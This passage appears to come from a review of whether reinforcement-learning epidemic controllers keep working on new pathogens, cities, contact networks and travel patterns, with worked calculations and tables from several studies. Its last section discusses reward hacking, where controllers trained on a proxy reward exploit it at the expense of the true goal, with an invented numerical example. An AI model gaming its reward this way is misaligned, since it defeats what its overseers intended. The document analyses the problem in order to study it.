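The range of the test was also easy, because every value of β lay between the two training values, so a controller trained on both only had to interpolate. It is unclear whether any controller was trained on both. The paper's introduction describes varying the disease parameters during training as well as testing, but the description of the experiment mentions only the two fixed values and could mean that a separate controller was trained on each. In that case, half the controllers were tested on faster pathogens than the one they had trained on, and half on slower ones. The move to a faster pathogen is the dangerous one, and an average over both groups would hide the difference.

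### The controller that always locked down

The noise-trained controller failed most clearly in the experiment. It chose lockdown more than 99% of the time against both pathogens, so it had stopped responding to the outbreak. Akrout and colleagues take this as a warning against blind randomisation.

This result is a reason for caution about training with noise in the counts of people. The noise left β and γ unchanged, so the controller never trained on a range of pathogens. The experiment did not test domain randomisation of β for comparison.

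The size of the noise may explain the lockdowns. Akrout and colleagues compared their simulators using a population of 500. If the second simulator adds between 1 and 10 people to the infectious group every day, it adds 5.5 on average. With a tenth of infectious people recovering daily, the group settles at about 55 people, or 11% of the population, even if a lockdown stops all transmission. Because the epidemic in that simulator never ends, permanent lockdown could be a reasonable policy there, though useless for a disease that people catch from each other.

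Training may also have failed. Akrout and colleagues ran PPO with the default settings of Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library. In *Planning Multiple Epidemic Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, Mai, Gupta and colleagues (2023) found that PPO with the same defaults failed to converge on their epidemic problems, and they switched to another implementation with different settings. Akrout and colleagues do not report how many times they repeated the training. Their 5,000 episodes give a precise average score for the controllers they trained, but do not show whether a second training run would have produced similar ones. They call for more simulations to confirm the benefit of the agent-based model.

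The experiment shows only that, in a small, fully mixed population, two kinds of frozen controller kept most of their reward as R0 varied between 2 and 8, under a scoring rule that seems to have tolerated large outbreaks. It does not establish that randomness was the cause.

### COVID-19 variants in King County and Beijing

More detailed simulations have also varied the pathogen, and two of them gave their controllers the memory they need in theory. *PaCAR* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) trained a DQN with a Transformer, a type of network that weighs the entries in a sequence against one another. *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control* (Bolshov and Chumachenko, 2026), a review of 13 studies, summarises the set-up and results. PaCAR's simulator follows more than 10 million individuals. Every three days the controller picks one of four packages of restrictions, using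 reported cases, its own earlier decisions and the number of people vaccinated. It performed best with the last 20 days as input. Five days gave too little context, and 40 days diluted the useful information.

Guo and colleagues ran the program on King County in the United States (2.23 million people) and Beijing (21 million). They compared it with fixed levels of restriction and with imitations of the Chinese and Swedish governments' strategies.

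| Setting | Days until the outbreak ended | Days of lockdown | Days of lockdown under the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| King County, no vaccine | 41 | 6 | Longer, in outbreaks of 118 to 141 days |
| King County, Alpha variant, vaccine | 41 | 0 | Not given in the review |
| King County, Delta variant, vaccine | 47 | 18 | 37 to 45 |
| Beijing, Delta variant | 87 | 6 | 59 under the strictest |

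Only one comparison in the table changes the pathogen and little else. In a vaccinated King County, the controller used no lockdown against Alpha and 18 days against the more contagious Delta. The comparison between King County and Beijing also changes the city, so the drop from 18 lockdown days to 6 can't be attributed to the virus.

Either a single frozen controller trained on both speeds of spread or two controllers, each trained on its own variant, could have produced the change between Alpha and Delta. A single controller could have told the variants apart because its 20 days of input would show Delta cases climbing faster. Bolshov and Chumachenko credit *PaCAR* with adaptability to different variants but do not say whether Guo and colleagues retrained it between them, and the figures alone are not enough to distinguish adaptation from retraining.

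Guo and colleagues also tested the program with R0 drawn from a uniform distribution. This is closer to a frozen test, because nobody can prepare a separate controller for a value that is unknown until the run begins. If training used the same distribution, though, the result is weaker evidence of transfer because the test is still interpolation.

The controller also acted while the outbreaks were small. In the unvaccinated King County runs, infections peaked below 30, compared with 1,447 to 1,857 under the non-adaptive alternatives. Those runs show early containment of a barely detectable outbreak. A faster pathogen tends to create a different problem, in which a slow initial response leaves the controller with an outbreak of a thousand cases.

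### Shenzhen with R0 from 2.0 to 6.5

Hi-RICE, which Luo, Yin and colleagues presented in *Architecting urban epidemic defense* (2025), covers a much wider range of transmission. Its developers work at the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology (SIAT), whose *Models & Algorithms* describes it as a two-level system that makes decisions for regions and for individuals. According to Bolshov and Chumachenko, it simulates 1.6 million people in 673 communities of Shenzhen over 150 days. Every day, learned controllers set the intensity of isolation, home quarantine and the confinement of whole communities in each region. A separate risk model then selects the residents these measures apply to, based on where they have been and how many people they have met.

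Luo and colleagues tested low, medium and high transmission, with R0 between 2.0 and 6.5. Even at 6.5, the share of people infected stayed below 0.324%, or about 5,200 people. Almost the whole population remained susceptible, so the control measures, rather than immunity, limited the spread. Stopping growth requires an 85% cut in transmission at an R0 of 6.5, compared with 50% at an R0 of 2.

The controllers started strictly and moved to lighter, targeted measures as cases fell. This pattern may transfer well, because starting too strictly is less dangerous than starting too loosely, and relaxing later limits the burden. The networks also retain information from earlier days. But Bolshov and Chumachenko again do not say whether Luo and colleagues used one set of controllers for all three levels or trained a new set for each. They report that Hi-RICE was robust to uncertainty about R0 but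 do not say how much performance it lost. Some of that robustness may come from the risk model, which picks out individuals regardless of what the regional controllers have learned.

The strength of such a claim depends on the range of R0 tested. The same review describes a controller by Du and colleagues for Changchun and Shanghai as robust for R0 between 7.5 and 8.5. Across that range, the necessary cut in transmission rises only from 86.7% to 88.2%, so a controller that ignored the difference would perform almost as well.

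### From COVID-19 to polio, influenza and measles

*Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (Chen and Zilka, 2025) changes the pathogen the most, judging by the names of the diseases. Its controller is a Pareto-conditioned network, which takes a desired combination of infections, deaths and economic cost among its inputs, so one network can produce a strict or lenient plan on request. Each day it sets closures, quarantine and vaccination on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulator is a compartmental model with random fluctuations, run for 50 days on 68,000 simulated people representing the UK population. Chen and Zilka fitted its transmission rate to periods of uncontrolled COVID-19 spread in many countries.

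The simulations represented other diseases by changing only the rates. Polio had 1.75 times the transmission rate of COVID-19, a mortality of 23% and slower recovery. Influenza had half the transmission rate of COVID-19 and a mortality of 0.1%. With the same starting point and goals, the measures against polio cost about three times as much as those against COVID-19, and deaths still peaked four times higher. Influenza needed little beyond mild quarantine, at about half the economic cost of the COVID-19 measures.

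Most of this follows from the equations of the simulator, without any learning. Let σ be the chance of infection per contact, μ the number of daily contacts and φ the daily recovery rate. Closures at level a divide contacts by 1 + 0.2a, and quarantine at level a removes a further 0.01a of infected people per day. If both measures run at the same level, infections stop growing when

σμ / (1 + 0.2a) = φ + 0.01a

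Solving for *a* gives the weakest sufficient level. The table leaves out random fluctuations, deaths and new vaccinations. Counting deaths would lower the polio figures somewhat.

| Disease | σμ per day | φ per day | Reproduction number with no measures | Weakest sufficient level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0 |
| COVID-19 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Polio | 0.35 | 0.10 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
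| Measles, 85% vaccinated | 0.14 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Measles, 80% vaccinated | 0.19 | 0.12 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

(For measles, σμ already allows for vaccinated people, who catch the disease at 1% of the usual rate.)

The calculation roughly matches the learned behaviour. Chen and Zilka report that the balanced plan for COVID-19 stayed below level 3, and that the economic loss from measles tripled when vaccination dropped from 85% to 80%, the same ratio as 1.8 to 0.6. Their test of denser cities, with 15 or 20 daily contacts instead of 10, changes the same product σμ, so in this simulator a more crowded city has the same effect as a more contagious virus.

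The influenza settings imply a reproduction number of 0.7, at which the outbreak dies out with no measures at all, so the finding that mild measures suffice follows from the settings. Libin and colleagues used an R0 of 1.8 or 2.4 for pandemic influenza in their study of British school closures. The measles settings are also mild. They imply an R0 of 7.5 in a population without immunity, while the usual estimates are 12 to 18. At 7.5, vaccination coverage of about 88% is enough to stop the spread, yet Chen and Zilka treat agreement with the World Health Organization's 95% target as support for the model. They acknowledge that they had no detailed case data with which to check the versions for other diseases.

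For the new diseases, Chen and Zilka describe only how they changed the simulator, not whether they retrained the controller. They write that it adapts "without retraining", but the phrase refers to different priorities and different sizes of outbreak. The test on outbreak size was fairly demanding, because training episodes began with 1 to 20 infected people, while the tests began with 10, 100 or 1,000. The controller responded to the larger outbreaks with stronger early measures.

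The controller's input is the desired outcome and the sizes of the five population groups, with nothing about the disease. On the first day, the input for 1,000 infected people is the same whether they have polio or influenza, so a frozen network with the same desired outcome would choose from the same measures against both. It also has no memory, so its choices could differ only once the group sizes diverged. If the plans differed from the outset, either Chen and Zilka retrained the network, or they gave it a new desired outcome that already reflected what the disease could do. Neither would show that a rule learned on COVID-19 works on polio. The study does show that the framework is easy to apply to another disease once somebody supplies the rates.

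### The case against a universal plan

Mai and colleagues argue that no ready-made plan can work for every outbreak, region and population, partly because diseases spread in different ways. The measures that contain Ebola, which passes through infected bodily fluids, differ from those that contain influenza. A measure's effectiveness can also vary between similar diseases or from year to year. Influenza vaccines, for example, are 40% to 60% effective, depending on how well they match the season's strains. New variants also appear during an outbreak, and the costs and benefits of combined measures are hard to separate even afterwards.

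This is a strong argument against transferring a schedule, such as "close schools for 120 days", and a weaker one against a controller that reads the state of the outbreak each week. However, Mai and colleagues extend the point to learned controllers, which they stress depend heavily on the simulator's rates and costs. For instance, making workplace closures cheaper or more effective could lead a controller to use them when it otherwise never would.

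They trained PPO on six problems, which combined three disease models of increasing complexity with two sets of measures, for a population of 2 million over one year. The resulting plans were similar. In the one they describe in detail, masks and vaccination run at full strength for almost 150 days and then relax, and schools and workplaces never close. This similarity may reflect the prices, which were the same in all six problems, rather than a universal plan. Masks cost 5 cents per person per day, while closures cost $1.80 per person affected. The problems differ in the number of compartments and the available measures, but they do not test a change in transmission.

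The experiment shows that retraining can fail too if the algorithm's settings suit only the problem on which they were tuned. Mai and colleagues tuned a second algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), on the simplest problem and reused its settings on the other five. On two of those, the retrained controllers did worse on average than a lax hand-written plan. In one, a two-dose vaccination model with all four measures, SAC's costs averaged $200 million, compared with $116 million for the lax plan and $81 million for PPO, which needed no retuning between problems.

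Retraining with PPO took only about three hours on the most complex problem. A health authority facing a new pathogen could easily wait that long, which weakens the practical case for relying on a frozen controller. But Mai and colleagues assume that the transmission and recovery rates are known, and that the number of people in each group is fully observed. Nobody has those numbers in the first weeks of a new disease, which is when a controller that transfers would be most useful.

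### Route and timing of transmission

All of these experiments vary how much a pathogen spreads but change little about how or when it spreads. Akrout and colleagues kept the average infectious period at ten days. In Chen and Zilka's simulator, it ranges from about seven to ten days, and there is no exposed group, so people become infectious as soon as they are infected. The tests of *PaCAR* and Hi-RICE cover variants of COVID-19 and respiratory infections that spread at different speeds. Wan and colleagues tried a less infectious H1N1 influenza, but with a controller that re-estimates its model as data arrive.

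Changing only a simulation's rates to represent polio leaves out important features of the disease. The virus spreads largely through faeces and contaminated water, and most people who carry it have no symptoms. Quarantining known cases would therefore miss most carriers, but in Chen and Zilka's version, quarantine draws on everyone infected. The simulated controller could learn to rely on a measure that would do little against the actual disease. Mosquito-borne diseases differ from airborne ones even more than polio does. In simulations of Cali, Colombia, measures that succeeded against an airborne disease did not work as well against a mosquito-borne one, though those measures were set by hand rather than by a learned controller.

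None of these studies reports moving a frozen controller to a disease with a different route of transmission, a different latent period or a different share of spread before symptoms. Bolshov and Chumachenko likewise find that few studies check whether controllers transfer beyond the setting of their simulation. A first test could keep R0 and the infectious period fixed and raise only θ, the share of transmission from people without symptoms, from the level of SARS to that of influenza. It would record whether a controller that had learned to depend on isolation ever turned to another measure. This test would not need a new simulator of polio or dengue.

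## Simulation experiments that change the city

A controller's new city may have more residents than the old one, different commuting patterns, a different contact network, or all three. Researchers have varied each of these in simulation while keeping the pathogen mostly unchanged.

### More people

Population size on its own should matter little. Dividing the SIR equations by N gives equations for the shares s = S/N and i = I/N:

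ds/dt = −β s i

di/dt = β s i − γ i

N has dropped out, so an outbreak that starts with the same share of people infected follows the same course in a town of 1,000 and a city of a million. The control problem is therefore the same in both places if the controller's inputs and reward are expressed as shares of the population.

In 2020, Kompella and colleagues moved a controller from a town of 1,000 people to one of 10,000, and their test fits this argument. Their penalty for overcrowded hospitals is relative to capacity, so it stays the same if beds and patients both grow tenfold. Their simulator adds effects that the equations leave out, but most of them probably made the larger town easier to control. Random fluctuations there are about √10, or 3.2, times smaller relative to the number of cases. Chains of infection are also longer there. Kompella and colleagues point out that in a community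 of 1,000 it is easy to be a contact of a contact of an infected person.

The threshold for intervention may also have helped the controller in the larger town. In the experiments, the government does nothing until at least five people are infected. If that threshold stayed the same in the larger town, an outbreak growing at 0.2 per day would take another ln(10)/0.2 ≈ 12 days to infect the same share of people, giving the controller that much more time to act. Moving from a large town to a small one would be a harder test, because outbreaks would be more random than those in training.

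Kompella and colleagues did not train a second controller in the town of 10,000, so the transfer loss is unknown. They did vary how often the controller could change the rules, which also varies between real governments. The controller had learned to decide every day, but it still performed well when it could act only every three days. Weekly decisions lowered its reward slightly.

### Different journeys

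Song, Zong and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Epidemic Control*, trained a controller called DURLECA to restrict travel within Beijing. Their data came from a mobile phone operator and cover 544,623 residents in a grid of 323 regions, with hourly counts of people travelling from one region to another. Every four hours, the controller sets the share of travellers, from 0 to 1, who may make each of these trips. Its reward falls steeply as the number of hospital patients grows and when any one region stays restricted for long. When the controller started 20 days into an outbreak of a disease with an R0 of 2.1, it preserved 76% of journeys, and about 1% of the population caught the disease.

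In the same simulations, 0.6% of residents were infected when a fixed rule allowed 15% of all journeys, and 52% were infected when it allowed 20%. In this model, a 15% quota in a city whose residents travel a third more would allow as many journeys per resident as a 20% quota in the original city. A fixed quota that contained the disease in one city could therefore fail in the other.

DURLECA reads travel through a graph neural network, which treats the regions as points and the flows of people as links between them. For every region i, each layer of the network computes two summaries:

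stay_i = (1 − Σ_j M_ij/N_i) f_i

in_i = Σ_j (M_ji/N_i) f_j

Here f_i is a list of numbers describing region i, such as its hospital patients and how fast they are increasing. M_ij is the number of people travelling from i to j in the next hour, and N_i is the region's population. The first summary represents the people who stay and the second the people who arrive. The layer then combines them into a new description of the region:

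new f_i = σ(W [in_i, stay_i] + B)

where W and B are learned weights and σ is a simple non-linear function. DURLECA has four of these layers, one for each of the next four hours of expected travel.

Take a region of 1,000 people with two hospital patients. In the next hour 100 residents leave, 50 people arrive from a region with 20 patients, and 30 arrive from a region with none. For the patient count, the first summary is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the second is 0.05 × 20 + 0.03 × 0 = 1.0. More than a third of the total comes from one badly affected neighbour, even though its travellers are only 5% of the region's population. (The patients themselves do not travel in this model, but they are a sign of infected people who do.)

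Every region uses the same W and B, so the number of weights does not depend on the number of regions. The same layer works in a city with 27 regions and in one with 500, although the sums are longer in the larger city. Song and colleagues do not explain how the network turns its descriptions of regions into quotas for pairs of regions. That step would also have to handle any number of regions before the whole controller could be used in a city of a different size.

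The controller needed the flow-weighted sums even in Beijing. When Song and colleagues replaced them with a plain average over connected regions, ignoring how many people travelled, the controller failed to learn a usable rule. A version that weighted the connected regions more crudely preserved only 6% of journeys.

An ordinary network cannot be resized like this. In *Deep reinforcement learning for large-scale epidemic control*, Libin, Moonens and colleagues (2020) trained one to close schools in 11 neighbouring districts of Cornwall and Devon. Each district supplies 17 inputs, which are the four SEIR groups for each of four age bands plus the number of closure weeks left. The network therefore has 187 inputs and 11 outputs, one per district. Its first layer multiplies the inputs by a table of weights with 187 columns. Adding a twelfth district would raise the number of inputs to 204, and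 the last 17 would have no weights.

Another region with exactly 11 districts would fit the controller's input, but the controller could still go wrong. The first 17 columns hold what the network learned about one particular district and its commuters. In the new region, those columns would receive figures from a district with different neighbours, and nothing in the input would indicate the change.

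In *Pandemic policy assessment by artificial intelligence*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested a frozen controller on altered travel by swapping the journeys of different days. They report that the trained controller "still works" but give no figures. The change was small. Their data cover only January 2019, which they repeated 24 times to make the simulation long enough, so the swapped days probably came from the month the controller had trained on. The journeys still connected the same 323 regions. The controller also receives the expected travel for the next four hours, so it could observe the change directly.

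Song and colleagues warn that a trained model may overfit its simulated environment and generalise poorly to other cities, and they don't treat this result as evidence that the controller would work elsewhere. They think a controller can transfer if its inputs are sufficient, the network makes full use of them, and the new setting has no hidden parameters, such as an unusual vaccination programme. Otherwise they recommend retraining.

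By that standard, a controller trained in Beijing should not be used in another city unchanged. It observes journeys, but its inputs do not include the transmission rates among travellers and among people who stay put. Hospital capacity and the public's tolerance for restrictions are also missing from its inputs and enter only through the reward. The standard also does not account for worlds that a controller can observe completely but has never encountered in training, which are the subject of Ghosh and colleagues' proofs. In the Beijing data, the average resident has an 18% chance of travelling in any given hour. A controller trained only there has no experience of a city where the figure is 30%, even if its inputs list every journey.

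A strategy learned in one city might not work in another with different travel patterns. When the controller could set a separate restriction for each region, it used some regions as what Song and colleagues call "flood-relief" channels. It let travellers from a badly affected region into a neighbouring one, which made the affected region's long restrictions easier to bear, and closed the neighbour's outgoing routes to stop the virus from spreading further. This works only if most travellers from the affected region want to go to that neighbour. In a city where everyone commutes to one centre, the relief region would be the centre itself, and closing its outgoing routes would stop people from going home.

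For these reasons, Song and colleagues propose in their 2022 paper to transfer conclusions about measures rather than the controllers. They trained 16 controllers for each of five levels of hospital capacity, kept the best, and plotted infections against the share of journeys preserved. Under a uniform city-wide restriction, infections stayed low until 42% of journeys were allowed. Each additional 1% of journeys added 27 infections below that threshold and 3,697 above it. Restrictions that varied by region raised the threshold to 80%, and restrictions on individual routes raised it to 88%. Song and colleagues consider such curves meaningful for other cities too. The ranking of the three types of restriction may well hold elsewhere, since finer restrictions can always reproduce coarser ones. But the thresholds come from one travel map and one R0, and if a city with a lower threshold allowed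 42% of journeys, it would already be in the range where infections rise steeply.

### Different contacts

Meirom, Maron and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Graph Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning and Graph Neural Networks*, changed the contact structure. At each step, their controller, RLGN, scores every person based on past test results and who met whom, then tests the people with the highest scores. Anyone who tests positive goes into isolation. One graph network in RLGN tracks how infection spreads from contact to contact. Another tracks how information spreads, because a single positive test changes how likely it is that people several contacts away are infected.

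A small example from the paper suggests why such a rule might still work in another city. An infected person, A, has just met B, who is now infected with probability p, and only one test is available. From the next step on, A will meet m₁ other people and B will meet m₂, A and B will meet again, and every meeting will pass on the infection.

- If A takes the test and goes into isolation, B infects m₂ people with probability p, so the expected number is p m₂.
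- If B takes the test, A infects m₁ people. With probability 1 − p, B was still healthy and stays free, catches the disease from A, and infects m₂ more. The expected number is m₁ + (1 − p) m₂.

Testing B is better when 2p is greater than 1 + m₁/m₂. With p = 0.9, m₁ = 10 and m₂ = 50, testing A leads to 45 expected infections and testing B to 15, even though A is certainly infected and B is only probably infected. The calculation uses only these two people's contacts, so it holds equally in Montreal and in a random network.

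*How to Stop Epidemics* (2021), the abstract for the conference version of this work, lists three kinds of social network: networks divided into communities, "preferential attachment" networks, where a few people have very many contacts, and networks built from the statistics of real cellular tracking. According to the paper, the algorithms trained on random preferential-attachment networks of 1,000 people. If so, the results on tracking-based networks and on five much larger networks test a frozen controller on a different structure. The community networks are an exception. Meirom and colleagues plot the controller's progress during training on networks with three communities, so in that case they trained and tested on the same kind.

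The larger networks range from 5,000 to more than 100,000 members. The table gives the percentage of people still healthy after 20 steps when 1% are tested at each step.

| Network | RLGN | Supervised learning | Most central people first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research collaborations | 42.7 | 29.8 | 25.5 |
| Montreal, from Wi-Fi records | 39.7 | 23.1 | 12.8 |
| Portland, synthetic population | 3.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
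| Enron emails | 89.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |
| Friendships on a music service | 6.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 |

(The last column tests the people with the most contacts. The supervised program predicts who is infected and tests them.)

This is the best evidence so far that a frozen epidemic controller can work on a new contact structure. RLGN beat both alternatives on all five networks. The supervised program had trained on the same random networks as RLGN, so neither learned method had the advantage of having trained on the test networks. On a preferential-attachment network of 50,000 people, RLGN kept 51% healthy, compared with 21% for a supervised program that used a graph network.

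In Portland, RLGN more than doubled the share of healthy people, but over 96% of the population still caught the disease. Either the controller transferred badly or nothing could have contained that outbreak with so few tests. To tell which, we would need results from a controller trained on Portland's own network, and Meirom and colleagues report none. They do offer a reason to suspect that the outbreak could not be contained, because a densely connected network has so many paths between any two people that nobody is critical to the spread.

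On the community networks, RLGN contained the epidemic in about 60% of runs because it had learned to find the people who linked one community to another. The supervised program found many more infected people but failed to contain the epidemic. Most cities have people who link communities, and a controller can identify them from their contacts without other information about the city.

RLGN's task is easier than it would be in practice, though, because it receives a record of every past meeting and the probability that each one transmitted the disease, which would otherwise be one of the main hidden parameters. Email and music networks are also weak evidence of who breathes the same air. RLGN scores each person using their neighbourhood in the network, so Meirom and colleagues expect it to perform worse where distant parts of a network affect one another, and they leave open how far it generalises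 in that case. The results also don't establish whether a rule for closing schools or restricting travel would transfer as well, because one such decision affects thousands of people with different contacts.

### Whole cities

Good results in several cities don't by themselves show that one controller produced them all. This applies to Guo and colleagues' figures for King County and Beijing and to Du and colleagues' figures for Changchun and Shanghai. Wan and colleagues applied a controller to six Chinese cities, but it re-estimates its model from local data.

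In the DURLECA paper, Song and colleagues asked whether the system can generalise to different cities, but they represented other cities only by changing two numbers in the reward, one for hospital capacity and one for tolerance of long restrictions. They used Beijing's travel map throughout. When they raised the hospital-capacity number from 1 to 10, the share of journeys preserved rose from 38% to 90%. They trained five new controllers for each setting and reported the best, so the result is about the algorithm, not any controller it produced.

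Picking the best of five training runs matters for anyone who plans to retrain in a new city. DURLECA's training ends an episode early, with a large penalty, if infections or restrictions pass a limit. When Song and colleagues removed that safeguard, four of five runs produced a controller that locked down the whole city for a long time. A health authority that trained only once without the safeguard could easily have ended up with such a controller.

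Luo, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *H2-MARL*, used real travel data from four Chinese cities. They gave every district its own network, which sets daily quotas for travel from that district to all the others. During training, a network shared across the city evaluates their combined decisions. Guangzhou has 167 districts, central Chongqing 156, Wuxi 92 and Ezhou 27. Each district's network needs one output per district, so one trained in Guangzhou has 167 outputs and can't run in Ezhou. Luo and colleagues must therefore have trained new networks in each city, and they describe ten training runs for every configuration.

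A run counted as successful once every district had less than one new infection a day, provided that hospital patients stayed below 6.92 per 1,000 residents. The table gives the average number of days this took.

| Controller | Guangzhou | Wuxi | Chongqing | Ezhou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut travel to 10% when a day's new cases exceed 1 in 1,000 | Failed | Failed | 54 | 20 |
| Halve travel when a week's new cases exceed 1 in 1,000 | 27 | 30 | Failed | Failed |
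| Cut travel to 30%, then 10%, after any new case | 27 | 31 | Failed | 30 |
| Graph-network controller based on DURLECA | 27 | 30 | 21 | 23 |
| H2-MARL | 25 | 27 | 15 | 24 |

H2-MARL succeeded in all four cities and preserved 56% to 63% of journeys. Luo and colleagues list one set of training settings for all four, so the algorithm worked in each city without retuning, unlike the SAC algorithm in Mai and colleagues' experiments.

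The three hand-written rules are the only controllers in the table that stayed the same from city to city, and none worked in all four. The first was the fastest controller in Ezhou but failed in Guangzhou and Wuxi, even though its main trigger is a share of the population rather than a raw count. This doesn't prove that learned controllers transfer better than simple rules, because the learned ones had trained in each city and nobody had tuned the rules there. The travel maps also can't explain all the failures, because Luo and colleagues fitted their model to separate COVID-19 outbreaks, whose starting reproduction numbers ranged from 1.6 to 2.3.

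Their other experiments show that success at retraining in one city is no guarantee for the next. H2-MARL learns partly from stored decisions of a simple expert rule. Without those examples, it still succeeded in the three larger cities but failed in Ezhou. A version that lacked the automatic balance between hospital strain and lost travel failed only in Wuxi. Anyone who had tried either version in Guangzhou alone would have had no warning. (Luo and colleagues also report a test of "generalization ability", but it varies the disease and the reward within Guangzhou.)

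In 2020, Libin and colleagues wrote that the best methods could handle only about ten cooperating agents. Coordination has improved a lot since then, but moving a controller to another city has not become easier in the same way. DURLECA's layers share their weights across regions, while each of H2-MARL's networks is specific to one district of one city.

### How much the best plan differs between places

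If the same plan were best everywhere, even a controller that ignored its surroundings would transfer perfectly. Libin and colleagues came close to measuring how much the best plan varies between places. Their 2020 model of pandemic influenza covers the 379 administrative districts of Great Britain, with census data for each district and commuting between them. They chose Barnsley, whose age structure is close to the national average, and nine districts with extreme age structures.

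They worked out the best possible plan for these ten districts. To do this, they removed chance from the model, so that each district had a single epidemic curve, and described a plan as a list of weeks, each with schools open or closed. No epidemic lasted more than 25 weeks. With up to six weeks of closure allowed, there are at most 245,506 plans, few enough for a computer to try them all. They repeated the search for closure budgets of two, four and six weeks and for R0 values of 1.8 and 2.4.

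Libin and colleagues then trained a separate PPO controller for each of the 60 combinations, in the version of the model that includes chance. Every controller matched the result of the best plan. They had tuned the algorithm's settings on another district, Greenwich, with an R0 of 1.8, and never adjusted them afterwards. These results are unusually strong evidence that an algorithm can be retrained in a new place, because the best achievable result was known in advance. However, the experiment did not test whether a controller trained in one district would work in another.

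The published results give the reduction in infections under each best plan but not the weeks in which schools closed, so they don't show directly how much the plans differ. Age structure alone probably changes the plans little in this model. All districts use contact patterns from the same national survey, corrected for the local age mix. The number that converts these patterns into an R0 hardly varies across the country (variance 0.001), and the ten districts shared the same R0 in each comparison.

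R0 itself should matter much more. The model has an average latent period of one day and an infectious period of 1.8 days, so the early growth rate r satisfies

(r + 1)(r + 1/1.8) = R0/1.8

The growth rate is about 0.25 per day for an R0 of 1.8 and 0.40 for an R0 of 2.4. Infections therefore take 37 days to multiply by 10,000 at the lower R0 and 23 days at the higher one. A two-week closure timed for the slower strain could start two weeks after the faster strain had reached the same size. Population also affects timing, but by less. If two outbreaks start with the same number of cases, a district with ten times as many people reaches any given share of infections about nine days later at an R0 of 1.8, and six days later at 2.4. A calendar of closure weeks would be mistimed in all these cases.

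A direct test would take very little work. Running Barnsley's best plan in the other nine districts and comparing it with each district's own best plan would give the exact transfer loss for a fixed schedule. The same test would work for the trained controllers, since each has 17 inputs and one output and would fit any district in the country.

A district's best plan also depends on its neighbours, as the experiment in Cornwall and Devon showed. Libin and colleagues trained 11 controllers separately, using the procedure for single districts, and then ran them together in the full model of Great Britain. A single network that controlled all 11 districts prevented more infections at both values of R0. The separate controllers had, in effect, moved from isolated districts to connected ones, while the joint network had been trained on connected districts. The joint network could also see all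 11 districts at once, so the difference combines the loss from the move with the gain from coordination. The difference was larger at an R0 of 1.8 than at 2.4, and Libin and colleagues suspect that a faster epidemic leaves less time for a better plan to help.

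## Simulation experiments with wrong rewards, missing observations and changed behaviour

A controller can also fail in the same city and against the same pathogen it trained on. Its reward may leave out something that people care about, its data may be late or incomplete, and people may stop responding to measures as they did in the simulator. Each fault leaves a different pattern in the record of the data the controller received, the measures it chose and what happened next, and an investigator would usually have this record.

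### A reward without political cost

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied wrong rewards in the simulated community that Kompella and colleagues built, with settings based on data from Austin, Texas. Each day the controller receives test results and raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions, of which there are five. Pan and colleagues defined a "true" reward that balances health, economic and political costs. They then trained controllers on a simpler stand-in, or proxy, that included infections and the severity of restrictions but left out political cost.

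Pan and colleagues trained PPO controllers with neural networks of different sizes. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward, and beyond a certain size the true reward dropped sharply because the controller had changed its strategy. In their example, the larger network tightened restrictions much earlier than the smaller one. It kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which the proxy rewarded. But it imposed its strictest stage when few people were in intensive care and the public could see little reason for it. Pan and colleagues warn that this could cause unrest.

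In a log, the restriction stage would peak while intensive-care occupancy was still close to zero. The recorded reward would stay high throughout, and the health figures would look excellent. To notice a problem, an investigator would need data that the reward does not use, such as public approval or the number of protests.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the true reward, which Pan and colleagues chose. An epidemiologist might prefer the larger network's policy, because Morris and colleagues found that acting a week early does less harm than acting a week late. The experiment shows that leaving a cost out of the reward changes what a capable controller does, not that early restrictions are a mistake. A second proxy that included all three costs but gave too little weight to health did not lower the true reward.

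When Pan and colleagues raised the rate of random testing, the controller earned about the same proxy reward and slightly less true reward, so better data did not make up for the wrong reward.

### How a proxy stops tracking the true goal

The political-cost proxy was not an obviously bad choice. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose a proxy because it matches the true goal in the situations they have in mind. They represent those situations with a reference controller, which for the pandemic simulator imitates a mixture of hand-written rules and strategies that governments used against COVID-19. Let P and T be the proxy and true rewards for a single step, with averages P̄ and T̄ and standard deviations σ_P and σ_T under the reference controller. The proxy's quality is the correlation

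r = E[ (P − P̄)/σ_P × (T − T̄)/σ_T ]

where E is the average over the states and actions that the reference controller meets. Any r above 0 qualifies as a correlated proxy. Reward hacking occurs when a controller trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference controller.

An invented example shows how a high correlation can fail to protect against this. Suppose there are only three kinds of day:

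| Kind of day | Proxy reward | True reward | Share under reference controller | Share after training on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few infections, open | −1 | −1 | 60% | 50% |
| Many infections, restricted | −6 | −6 | 38% | 0% |
| Few infections, restricted | −2 | −12 | 2% | 50% |
| Average proxy reward | | | −2.92 | −1.50 |
| Average true reward | | | −3.12 | −6.50 |

The two rewards differ only in how they score restrictions when infections are few. The reference controller so rarely imposes restrictions on such days that the correlation between the rewards is still r = 0.86. Training on the proxy makes these early restrictions common, because they avoid the heavily penalised days with many infections. The average proxy reward improves by about half, while the average true reward becomes more than twice as bad.

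In this example, days with a higher proxy reward still have a higher true reward after training. Pan and colleagues similarly compared the two rewards over 30 simulated runs per controller, and in most of their tasks the correlation stayed positive even when the controller was exploiting the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues compared individual states and actions instead, and found that the correlation broke down after training. A positive correlation measured on the trained controller is therefore only weak evidence that the controller isn't exploiting the proxy.

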